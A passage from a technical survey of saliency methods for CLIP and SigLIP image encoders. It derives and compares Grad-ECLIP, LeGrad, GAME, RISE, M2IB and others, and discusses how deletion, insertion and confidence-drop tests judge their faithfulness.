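with a linear $F$, leaving aside the division into attention heads. The final features at every position therefore enter the score, and the similarity splits into parts that add up:

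$$s_c = \sum_i a_i\, \frac{F(v_i) \cdot t_c}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert t_c \rVert}$$

For a ResNet, the tester can compute this sum directly and compare any other map with it. The sum accounts for only the final feature map, where each position already contains information from a wide area of the image.

SigLIP's final patch outputs also enter the score, through a learned query. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, adapted three methods to SigLIP 2, including MaskCLIP. Their version of MaskCLIP computes what the pooling layer would output if it gave one patch all the attention, and compares that output with the prompt. The resulting value has a clear meaning, but it can be high for a patch that the real pooling layer gives almost no weight. The objection to patch-text maps is weaker for ResNet and SigLIP encoders because their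 patch features do enter the score, but leaving out the attention weights can still put the patches in the wrong order.

### Grad-CAM and gScoreCAM

The previous section described Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, describe a version for vision transformers that uses the tokens $z_i$ of one layer:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i}, \qquad H_i = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot z_i)$$

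ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $n$ is the number of patches. The map depends heavily on the choice of layer. In CLIP's last layer, the gradients at the patches are zero, so averaging over the patches alone gives an empty map. If the average includes the class token, as it does in this version, $w$ is no longer zero, but the method multiplies it by patch outputs that don't affect the score. The result looks like a proper gradient map but is actually related to the raw patch-text map.

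Zhao et al. and Chen et al. avoid the problem by using the second-to-last layer. Bousselham et al. use layer 8 of 12 because it gave the best results. All three groups call the result Grad-CAM, so a claim about "Grad-CAM on CLIP" is ambiguous unless it includes the layer.

gScoreCAM uses gradients only to choose channels. A channel here is one number per position, which makes it a small image of its own. The method works as follows:

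1. Run the image through CLIP once and compute the gradients at the chosen layer.
2. Keep the 300 channels with the largest average gradient.
3. Enlarge each channel to the size of the image, multiply the image by it, and compute the CLIP score of the result.
4. Add up the 300 channels, weighted by a softmax over their scores.

ScoreCAM, the predecessor of gScoreCAM, uses every channel, which takes 3,072 runs for the ResNet that Chen and colleagues studied. gScoreCAM chooses channels by gradient, which helps only moderately. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, it located 20.8% of objects, compared with 18.6% for 300 randomly chosen channels.

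The scores come from the unmodified model, which is an advantage, but the channel weights depend on how the similarities are scaled before the softmax. If two masked images have similarities of 0.28 and 0.26, their channels get almost equal weights, in a ratio of 1.02 to 1. If the similarities are first multiplied by 100, the ratio is 7.4 to 1. The tester should record which scale the software uses.

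### Deriving Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues derive Grad-ECLIP from the structure of the last layer. They start with the class token's final vector, which is the sum of its initial vector and what each layer added to it. If we treat the final projection as linear, the image embedding and the similarity each split into one part per layer. For images, Grad-ECLIP keeps only the last layer's part, which depends on $o$.

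The next step approximates the score as a weighted sum of the channels of $o$. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights so that the approximation has the same gradient as the real score, which makes the weights equal to that gradient:

$$s \approx w \cdot o, \qquad w = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o}$$

Since $o$ is a sum over tokens, substituting it gives one term for each patch:

$$s \approx \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

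In each term, the channel weights $w$ determine whether the patch's value $v_i$ raises or lowers the score, and the spatial weight $a_i$ determines how much of that value reaches the class token. Keeping only the positive terms gives the derived map, $H_i = \text{ReLU}(a_i\, w \cdot v_i)$.

Zhao and colleagues do not use this map. They found that the softmax weights were extremely sparse, so that a few patches took nearly all the attention and the map looked just like the raw attention weights. They replaced the softmax with a "loosened" weight, which stretches the products of query and keys so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

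$$H_i = \text{ReLU}(\lambda_i\, w \cdot v_i), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{q_{cls} \cdot k_i - \min_j q_{cls} \cdot k_j}{\max_j q_{cls} \cdot k_j - \min_j q_{cls} \cdot k_j}$$

An example with only three patches shows how much this changes.

| Patch | $q_{cls} \cdot k_i / \sqrt{C}$ | Softmax weight | Loosened weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 10 | 0.879 | 1 |
| Head | 8 | 0.119 | 0.67 |
| Water | 4 | 0.002 | 0 |

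The class token's softmax weight is 7.4 times as large for the bill as for the head, but the loosened weight is only 1.5 times as large. The replacement can also exaggerate differences. If the products were 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the softmax weights would be nearly equal (0.37, 0.33 and 0.30), while the loosened weights would be 1, 0.5 and 0. The patch with the smallest product always gets a loosened weight of 0, so it disappears from the map however large its softmax weight is.

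To explain a margin, the tester subtracts the rival's gradient from $w$ before applying the ReLU, as in Finer-CAM with $\gamma = 1$.

### Does Grad-ECLIP still describe the original model?

Some of the approximations do little harm. For example, the split into layers leaves out the feed-forward blocks, but the score's gradient passes back through the last one, so $w$ includes that block's effect to first order.

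Matching the gradient has a less obvious consequence. The gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to the image embedding is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\lVert u \rVert}\left(\frac{t}{\lVert t \rVert} - s\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

and its product with $u$ is zero, because making an embedding longer does not change its direction. The approximation therefore has the right slope but not the right size. Even before the ReLU, the patch terms need not add up to 0.28 or whatever the similarity is, so the heat on the bill is not the bill's share of the score. At most, the map ranks the patches.

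Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer for empirical reasons. The derivation implies that adding the other layers would bring the map closer to the full score, but when Zhao and colleagues added them, the maps did worse in deletion and insertion tests. They attribute this to noise from the early layers. Another possible explanation is that the linear approximation fails over longer distances. In either case, Grad-ECLIP leaves out any information added to the class token before the last layer.

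The most serious departure is the single-head forward pass. CLIP divides the channels of each attention layer into groups called heads (12 in ViT-B/16), and each head computes its own softmax. For Grad-ECLIP, Zhao and colleagues run the attention layer as if it had one head covering all the channels, so the map comes from a slightly different network than the label does.

They compared the two versions on example images. With one head, the map concentrated on the object named in the prompt, while with the original heads it also highlighted some of the surroundings. They suggest that separate heads help CLIP encode more context. If so, the single-head map leaves out context that the original model uses, and someone looking for shortcuts needs to see that context, such as the water around a bird. The comparison is only visual, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's score depends on the context.

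Keeping the original heads is simple enough. The map before loosening becomes

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h} a_i^{h}\; w^{h} \cdot v_i^{h}\Big)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. A tester who wants to use Grad-ECLIP should compute both versions and check that the single-head network gives the same label and nearly the same similarities as CLIP. If it doesn't, the map explains a different classifier. Zhao and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests, which score edited images with CLIP, are better evidence about the original model than the derivation is.

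### LeGrad, GAME and Rollout

Other methods use gradients with respect to the attention weights, and they turn out to be close relatives of Grad-ECLIP. Because $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, increasing the attention to patch $i$ changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i} = w \cdot v_i$$

which is the same product as before. In the last layer, with a single head for simplicity, the methods differ mainly in the weight they give it.

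| Method | Last-layer term for patch $i$ |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM applied to the values | $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot v_i)$, up to a constant |
| LeGrad, if it used CLIP's own score | $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot v_i)$, up to a constant |
| GAME | $\text{ReLU}(a_i\, w \cdot v_i)$ |
| Grad-ECLIP | $\text{ReLU}(\lambda_i\, w \cdot v_i)$ |

The GAME term is the map that Zhao and colleagues derived and then loosened. They also tested Grad-ECLIP without any spatial weight (the first row), which produced maps with more noise around the objects and slightly worse results in deletion and insertion tests.

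LeGrad computes gradients with respect to the attention weights in every layer, discards negative values, and averages over heads, tokens and layers. As Bousselham and colleagues describe it, the gradients come from a separate score for each layer, which compares the average of all that layer's tokens with the prompt, rather than from CLIP's score. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 196 of the 197 tokens in this average are patch outputs that CLIP discards. LeGrad's maps therefore explain a related score, and only tests can show whether they are also faithful to CLIP's similarity.

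GAME (Generic Attention-Model Explainability) follows relevance through all the layers. It starts with a table $R$ in which each token is relevant only to itself, and updates the table at each layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R, \qquad \bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A} \odot A\right)$$

Here $A$ is the layer's attention weights and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The map is the class token's row of the final table. GAME works on the unmodified model and includes indirect routes, where content from one patch reaches the class token through another patch. However, it discards negative effects at every layer, so it misses cases where two negative steps together raise the score.

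Rollout is older and uses no gradients. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention weights, to account for what a token keeps of itself, and multiplies the results across layers:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

The prompt does not appear in this formula, so rollout gives the same map for "duck", "goose" and "tractor" and cannot explain why one of them scored highest. Wang and colleagues add that attention weights alone leave out the values, which contain the content the class token collects.

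Bousselham and colleagues observed that raw attention often highlights a few spots in the background, and that maps built on it, including GAME's, show similar artefacts. Highlighting these spots may be correct at the level of tokens, if the class token takes information from those positions in the last layer. It would still be misleading about the pixels, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed content across the image.

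### Adapting these methods to SigLIP

For GAME, Baniecki and colleagues replace the class token with the learned query of SigLIP's pooling layer. Their version of Grad-ECLIP fits SigLIP less closely. It averages the gradients over all the final patch outputs and computes the spatial weight in the last encoder layer by comparing each patch's key with the average query. Neither factor includes the pooling layer's attention to each patch, although that attention determines what enters the score. For LeGrad, Bousselham and colleagues apply the pooling layer to every layer's tokens, which gives SigLIP's real score at the last layer and artificial scores at earlier layers.

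They also found that every method they tried on SigLIP highlighted certain background areas, whatever the prompt. Their correction computes a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and sets the original map to zero wherever the second one exceeds 0.8. This makes the maps cleaner, but if the score depends on something in those areas, the corrected map no longer shows it. A tester should therefore run the faithfulness tests on the maps before and after this step.

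### Random masks and the information bottleneck

RISE treats the model as a closed box. It covers the image with many random masks, records the target score for each masked image, and gives each region the average score of the masks that left it visible:

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} s(x \odot m_j)\; m_j(p)$$

Here $m_j(p)$ is 1 if mask $j$ leaves region $p$ visible and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the expected share of masks that leave it visible. The score $s$ can be any of the target scores from the previous section, and it always comes from the original model. The drawback is that masked images look unlike anything in CLIP's training data.

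Zhao and colleagues judged RISE the worst of the methods they compared by eye, and left it out of their deletion and insertion tests because it takes too long. RISE may be noisy on CLIP because the number of masks that leave a region visible varies by chance. Suppose it uses 4,000 masks, each region is visible in about half of them, and the similarities are all near 0.25. The number then varies by about 1.6%, which shifts the map by about 0.004. If hiding the bill lowers the similarity by 0.01, the bill's real effect on the map is only about 0.005. Dividing by the actual number of masks that left the region visible, instead of the expected number, removes this error.

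M2IB, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds noise inside the network instead of covering pixels. At one chosen layer, it replaces the activations $f$ with a mixture of signal and noise,

$$Z = \lambda \odot f + \sigma\,(1-\lambda) \odot \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. An entry of $\lambda$ equal to 1 keeps the signal, and 0 replaces it with noise. For each pair of image and text, an optimiser adjusts $\lambda$ to make the similarity to the text high while letting through as little information as possible, and a constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two aims. The map shows where the signal survives.

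This objective rewards high similarity, even above the original value, so the optimiser can remove content that counted against the prompt. The optimiser also tends to drop redundant content. In the earlier example, the bill and the water could largely substitute for each other, so keeping one is nearly as good as keeping both. With a large enough $\beta$, the map may show only the bill, even though the water would have supported the label just as well. The result also depends on the layer and on $\sigma$, so a tester should fix both, along with $\beta$, in advance.

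### Comparing the methods

Zhao and colleagues timed most of these methods on the same RTX 3090 graphics card. At the speeds they measured, mapping the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 14 minutes with Grad-ECLIP and 87 hours with RISE. CLIP Surgery was slow for a method that needs no gradients, perhaps because it has to embed many extra prompts. In a separate comparison, Bousselham and colleagues measured 96 images per second for LeGrad and 108 for Grad-CAM.

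*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that explanation maps of CLIP models can be shifted to irrelevant regions while the predicted label stays the same. Computing a map quickly and deriving it cleanly do not prevent this.

| Method | What it reads | Depends on the prompt? | Alters the model? | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | Last-layer values | Yes | Yes, drops the last layer's attention weights | 0.012 s |
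| CLIP Surgery | Patch features from a second path | Yes, and on the other prompts | Yes, changes attention and skips feed-forward blocks | 2.9 s |
| Grad-CAM | Tokens of one layer and their gradients | Yes | No | 0.011 s |
| gScoreCAM | Channels of one layer and scores of masked images | Yes | No, alters the image | About 300 runs of the model |
| Grad-ECLIP | Last-layer values, keys and gradient | Yes | Yes, merges the attention heads | 0.017 s |
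| LeGrad | Gradients for the attention weights of all layers | Yes | No, but replaces the score | About 0.010 s (separate comparison) |
| Rollout | Attention weights of all layers | No | No | 0.030 s |
| GAME | Attention weights of all layers and their gradients | Yes | No | 0.023 s |
| RISE | Scores of randomly masked images | Yes | No, alters the image | 6.2 s |
| M2IB | Similarity with noise added at one layer | Yes | Yes, adds noise while computing the map | 0.58 s |

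## Running deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests check a saliency map against the classifier's scores. If the regions that a map ranks highest matter to the classifier, removing them should lower the score quickly, and an image that contains only those regions should already score well. Neither test depends on how a method computes its maps, so a tester can use them to compare very different methods. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the random-mask method of the previous section, also proposed both tests as a way to judge explanations without relying on human opinion.

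### The procedure

1. Compute the map once, on the intact image.
2. Rank the pixels or patches from most to least salient.
3. For the deletion test, overwrite the top-ranked share of the image, such as 0.5%, with a replacement value such as black or blur.
4. Run the classifier on the edited image and record the score. The prompts stay the same, so the text encoder needs to run only once.
5. Overwrite the next share as well, record the score again, and continue to the chosen stopping point.
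6. For the insertion test, start with an image that contains only the replacement value, and restore the original content in the same order.
7. Average the recorded scores of each test.

If $x_{del}^{(n)}$ and $x_{ins}^{(n)}$ are the edited images after $n$ of $N$ steps, and $s$ is the recorded score, then

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s\big(x_{del}^{(n)}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s\big(x_{ins}^{(n)}\big)$$

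A faithful map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Each is an average that approximates the area under the curve (AUC) of the classifier's score against the share of the image removed or added, which is why many papers call them deletion AUC and insertion AUC. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score combines the two into one number, and higher is better.

### A four-patch example

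Suppose a photograph is divided into four patches showing a duck's bill, its head, water and sky. The probability of "duck" is 0.90 for the intact image and 0.05 when all four patches are set to the replacement value. Map A ranks the patches bill, head, water, sky, and Map B ranks them in the reverse order.

| Step | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
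| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.1875 | 0.475 | 0.6875 | 0.40 |

Map A wins both tests. Its difference is 0.50, and map B's is −0.075.

The insertion columns repeat most of the numbers in the deletion columns. Adding the bill to an empty image produces the same picture as removing the sky, water and head from the full one, so map A's insertion curve is map B's deletion curve in reverse. Some studies, including *Learn to Rank* (2026), also remove the least salient regions first and expect the score to stay high. This is an insertion test in reverse if both tests use the same replacement value, but they often use different ones. For example, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) formally defines insertion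 as starting from a blurred image and deletion as setting pixels to zero.

Two exactly opposite rankings should get differences of equal size and opposite sign, but the plain average gives 0.50 and −0.075. It leaves out the starting image of each curve, which here raises both differences by 0.2125. Shanklin and colleagues use trapezoid weights, which include the starting image and give both ends half weight, and these give differences of 0.2875 and −0.2875. In a run of 100 steps across the whole image, the plain average would be off by less than 0.01, so the choice of weights matters mainly for short runs.

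### Step size and stopping point

The test ignores the order of pixels within a step. With steps of 10%, each step removes about 20 of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. If the duck's bill covers only 2% of the image, it disappears in the first step whether the map ranks it first or lower in the top 10%. Smaller steps test the ranking more finely but require more runs of the model.

Stopping early limits the test to the top of the ranking. If the four-patch test stopped after two removals, the deletion scores would be 0.30 and 0.775, and the gap between the maps would grow from 0.29 to 0.475. This suits maps that mark a few small details, but it doesn't test how the map ranks the rest of the image, and the scores can't be compared with those from a full run. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests a text-generating model, reports the score at 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels instead of a single average,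 so readers can see where two maps differ.

### From a 14 by 14 grid to pixels

Most maps of CLIP's vision transformers have one value per patch, and software then enlarges them to the size of the image, usually with smooth interpolation. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a step of 0.5% removes 251 pixels, nearly the 256 pixels of one patch. But after smoothing, the top 251 pixels may come from the centres of several salient patches, or from both sides of a border between two. The model then receives partly erased patches, each of which may still show enough of the bill to be useful.

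Removing whole patches avoids this. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* does so for a vision transformer, in steps of 5%. Its model is an ordinary trained classifier, but the procedure can also be applied to CLIP. If a method's maps have a different resolution, the tester can average each map over the patches before ranking them. Any comparison between methods should use the same enlargement and removal units for all of them.

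### Ties

Ranking pixels requires distinct values, which many maps lack. Grad-ECLIP, GAME and LeGrad all set negative values to zero, which can leave a large part of the image tied at zero. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) even found that Grad-CAM produced all-zero maps for many images of the class "None". Sorting software has to put tied pixels in some order, often by position. A deletion test on an all-zero map may therefore erase the image row by row from the top, giving a score that reflects the sorting routine rather than the map.

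Ties cause even more trouble when masking uses a threshold. In the formulas of *Assessing Representation Semantics*, each deletion step masks every location whose value is at or above a percentile of the map. On a flat map, every location meets that condition at every step, so the image is blank from the start. The matching test masks everything below the threshold, so on a flat map it never masks anything. Taken literally, these formulas give a flat map the best possible score on both tests, even though it contains no information.

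To avoid both problems, the tester can remove an exact number of patches per step, order tied patches at random, and average over several random orders. It also helps to report the share of tied patches, which shows how much of the ranking came from the map.

### Accuracy, probability or similarity

*RISE* recorded the probability of the class, while other studies record accuracy, similarity or a margin. The choice of measure should match the map's target score, and it also affects the curves.

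Accuracy counts each image only as right or wrong. In the four-patch example, with goose as the only rival, "duck" wins whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, so map A's deletion steps count as 0, 0, 0, 0 and map B's as 1, 1, 0, 0. A fall from 0.90 to 0.40 counts the same as a fall to 0.05. Accuracy therefore needs many images to give a smooth curve and is nearly useless for judging a single map. It also depends on the model. A classifier that is easily confused will get low deletion scores with almost any map, so comparing the scores of two models can't show which one's maps are more faithful.

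Similarity works for single images and needs no class list. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) set a precedent by recording the similarity between the original detection and the model's output on the partly hidden image. With CLIP, however, the similarity doesn't fall to zero when the content disappears. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) removed words from captions in order of importance, and the similarity to the image, multiplied by 100, fell only from 30.7 to 21.1 after five removals. Averages of such curves look alike even when the maps differ a lot.

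*Saliency-R1* rescales its scores so that the intact image gets 1 and the blank image gets 0. The same formula works for similarity:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \frac{s(x) - s(x_{blank})}{s(x_{intact}) - s(x_{blank})}$$

This does not change the order of the maps for any single image with a positive denominator. Over a dataset, it stops images with a large range of similarities from dominating the average. But if the blank image scores nearly as high as the intact one, the denominator is close to zero and that image can distort the result, so the tester needs a rule for excluding such images.

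Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution results have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, so studies should report those assumptions. For a deletion or insertion test, a study should report the removal unit, the replacement value, the step size, the rule for ties, the stopping point, the recorded score and the interpolation.

### The Grad-ECLIP study on ImageNet

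Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Each step removed or added 0.5% of the pixels. They recorded zero-shot accuracy over 1,000 classes at each of 100 steps, so the two tests together take 10 million runs of the image encoder for each method. The results below are for maps of the true label and use top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class.

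| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |

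Rollout and last-layer attention ignore the prompt, and they come last. Grad-CAM, computed here on the second-to-last layer, does little better.

One hundred steps of 0.5% cover only half the pixels, so the insertion test never shows more than half of the original image, and the deletion test never shows less than half. Under these conditions, even a random ranking would probably get a higher deletion score than insertion score. A negative difference, such as M2IB's −0.028, therefore doesn't mean that the maps are worse than chance. Measuring the chance level would require running a random control map through the same 100 steps.

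CLIP Surgery matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does clearly worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its maps, which give nearly the same high value to the whole object. The first deletion steps therefore remove arbitrary parts of the object instead of the most important ones, and accuracy falls slowly. In the insertion test, the maps still rank the object above the background, which is enough for accuracy to rise quickly.

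An arbitrary order within the object accounts for the slow deletion, but it should slow insertion as well. CLIP may also have more than one sufficient source of evidence. In the earlier photograph, for example, the bill and the water could largely substitute for each other. A map that marks only the bill does well on insertion because the bill is enough for the label, but badly on deletion because the water is still there. Shanklin and colleagues show that two established measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order for this kind of reason. Sufficiency, like insertion, measures how well the marked part supports the prediction on its own, while comprehensiveness, like deletion, measures how much the prediction suffers without it.

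A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping CLIP Surgery's object regions and reordering the pixels inside them by Grad-ECLIP's values. If the deletion score then fell to about 0.25, the flat maps would be the cause. If it stayed near 0.31, the maps would probably be missing evidence outside the object.

### A smaller repetition with a different result

Cui and Fan repeated the tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, with steps of 10% and random values as the replacement. They compared Grad-ECLIP with the variant that leaves out its spatial weight, the factor based on the class token's attention. Averaging their step-by-step accuracies gives these scores, next to those of Zhao and colleagues:

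| Study | Version | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | With spatial weight | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Without | 0.254 | 0.372 |
| Cui and Fan | With spatial weight | 0.228 | 0.388 |
| Cui and Fan | Without | 0.209 | 0.423 |

The spatial weight slightly improves the results of both tests in the original study but worsens both in the repetition. The studies differ in the sample, the step size and possibly the replacement, and it is unclear from the results which of these matters. A gain of about 0.01 under one protocol is weak support for a design choice.

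The end points of Cui and Fan's curves also look wrong. Ten steps of 10% should cover the whole image, so the last insertion step should restore the original accuracy of 71%, and the last deletion step should reduce accuracy to near 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Instead, the insertion curves end at 60% to 62% and the deletion curves at 6% to 8%, so the steps evidently covered less of the image than the description suggests. Readers can check the end points of a published curve this way in a few seconds.

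Cui and Fan's more serious objection is that Grad-ECLIP computes its maps using a single-head version of CLIP that does not give the same labels as the original. On 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes, merging the heads in the image encoder's last attention layer reduced accuracy from 55.90% to 2.22%. They conclude that the maps explain the altered model and not CLIP.

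Their result undermines the derivation of Grad-ECLIP, but not its deletion and insertion scores, which were measured on the original CLIP. Grad-ECLIP's ranking predicts which regions CLIP's accuracy depends on, and does so better than the other methods that Zhao and colleagues tested. There is no good explanation of why. Cui and Fan suggest that the gradient marks the regions to which the altered layer *should* attend more, and that the loosened spatial weight lets this signal dominate the map. The maps would then look right even where the altered model performs badly.

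### Captions instead of class names

Zhao and colleagues also tested longer texts, using photographs and captions from COCO. CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption (image retrieval) and the right caption for a photograph (caption retrieval). They edited each photograph according to its saliency map for the caption, put it back in the collection, and recorded how often the correct match still came first.

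| Method | Image retrieval, deletion | Image retrieval, insertion | Caption retrieval, deletion | Caption retrieval, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.206 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.189 |
| GAME | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.210 |
| M2IB | 0.179 | 0.147 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.238 | 0.177 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.172 | 0.103 | 0.216 | 0.115 |

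Grad-ECLIP has the largest difference between insertion and deletion on both tasks, but its lead is smaller than on ImageNet. For caption retrieval, MaskCLIP is slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on deletion, and GAME is slightly better on insertion. CLIP Surgery, which came second on ImageNet, falls behind MaskCLIP, GAME and M2IB on both tasks, so a ranking of methods on class names doesn't carry over to captions. CLIP Surgery may do worse here because a caption mentions several objects and their surroundings, so a map that covers one object neatly leaves out more of what the match depends on.

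The spatial weight also matters more here. Removing it lowers Grad-ECLIP's difference from 0.033 to 0.001 for image retrieval and from 0.051 to −0.009 for caption retrieval.

### Deleting words

The same tests apply to methods that also rate the words of the text. Zhao and colleagues deleted or inserted five words per caption, one at a time, and measured retrieval with the intact photograph. For caption retrieval, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.177 on deletion and 0.254 on insertion, and GAME scored 0.208 and 0.230. M2IB scored 0.426 and 0.024, so deleting its top-ranked words did little harm and inserting them did little to identify the photograph. A method that ranked words such as "a" and "on" above the nouns would produce this result.

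Cui and Fan ran a comparable deletion test on 1,000 COCO samples, using similarity as the score. After five removals, the similarity had fallen to 21.1 with Grad-ECLIP's ranking and to 22.0 without the spatial weight. The spatial weight therefore helped for words in both studies.

Deleting a word from a text leaves no gap to fill, unlike removing part of an image. But the remaining text is often ungrammatical, and the words after the deleted one move to new positions. Deleting five words also removes a different share of each text, perhaps half of a caption but all of "a photo of a duck".

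### Deleting concepts and internal components

The tests also work on parts of CLIP's internal representation. *From What to How* (2025) splits CLIP's activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a small number of active features. For 5,000 ImageNet images, it set the ten components with the highest importance scores to zero one after another and recorded the similarity to the class label. Random orders did worst across all models and settings, so the importance scores were informative about the similarity.

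*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* describes a similar but much weaker test. The method approximates CLIP's class score as a sum of concept contributions. The test "removes" the top concepts by subtracting their contributions from that sum, then reports the drop, which always equals the total subtracted. CLIP never runs on a changed input, so the test could not have shown that the concepts were irrelevant to CLIP.

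### Confidence drop and confidence increase

Some studies use one edited version of each image instead of a whole curve. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduced this procedure for conventional classifiers. The tester gives the model only the parts of the image that the map highlights, then records how far the model's confidence falls on average and how often it rises.

Wang and colleagues adapted both measures to CLIP when they evaluated M2IB. They multiply each pixel by its map value, so that a pixel with a value of 1 stays as it is and one with a value of 0 turns black. If $o_i$ is the similarity between the original image and its text, and $e_i$ the similarity after this edit, then

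$$\text{Drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\; o_i - e_i), \qquad \text{Increase} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,e_i > o_i\,]$$

where $N$ is now the number of images and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A small drop and a frequent increase are good. For text, they keep the top half of the tokens and blank out the rest.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) gives the original version of the drop, which divides each fall in confidence by the original confidence. A fall from 0.28 to 0.27 is a 3.6% drop in that version but a 1% drop under the formula of Wang and colleagues, so percentages from studies that use different formulas are not comparable.

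Multiplying an image by its own map differs from deletion and insertion because it uses the map's values, not only their order. Suppose one map gives the bill, head, water and sky the values 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is the same, so the deletion and insertion scores are identical. But multiplying by the first map darkens the picture slightly, while multiplying by the second leaves little visible except the bill. The first map will usually produce a smaller drop in confidence, even though it is no more accurate about which regions matter.

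*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* demonstrated this weakness with "Fake-CAM", a deliberately meaningless map that leaves almost the whole image visible. On ResNet-50, its average drop in confidence was 0.38%, compared with 32.99% for Grad-CAM and 8.61% for ScoreCAM, the best of the real methods. Fake-CAM also increased confidence most often, on 47.54% of images. A study that uses these measures should therefore report how much of the image each map leaves visible.

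The measures may also favour M2IB because it optimises for nearly the same thing they measure. On 2,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, Wang and colleagues found that M2IB did better than GAME on both measures, with a drop of 1.11% compared with 1.63%, and an increase in 41.55% of cases compared with 37.41%. In the ImageNet tests of Zhao and colleagues, GAME did better than M2IB on both deletion and insertion. The two studies used different images and different versions of CLIP, so the protocol may not be the only cause of the reversal.

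*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), which proposes a successor to M2IB called NIB, says it uses the confidence measures because deletion and insertion scores rely on task-specific confidence outputs and its image-caption data had no task labels. That isn't a strong reason, since both tests can record similarity to the caption instead.

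Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026) use the same measures in *TIB* to test a newer relative of M2IB, designed for images whose captions fit poorly. They cut each map off at a percentile instead of multiplying by it, which limits the advantage of broad maps. On 5,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, the drop was similar for TIB (1.00%), NIB (1.03%) and M2IB (1.11%), but much larger for Grad-CAM (8.07%). On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of particular objects, Grad-CAM and M2IB rank in opposite order on the two measures. Grad-CAM raised the similarity slightly more often (46.38% of cases against 45.52%), but its average drop was more than twice as large (1.98% against 0.84%).

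## Choosing how to remove part of an image

An image encoder needs a full grid of pixels, so a tester who removes the bill from a duck photograph must replace it with something, and the replacement also affects the model's output. The main objection to deletion and insertion tests is therefore that the score may fall because the edited image is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not the bill mattered.

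Recent studies still fill the removed regions in different ways. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses grey, and *Learn to Rank* reports results for a black image. Agarwal and colleagues use random noise for deletion and a blank canvas for insertion.

### When the holes decide the label

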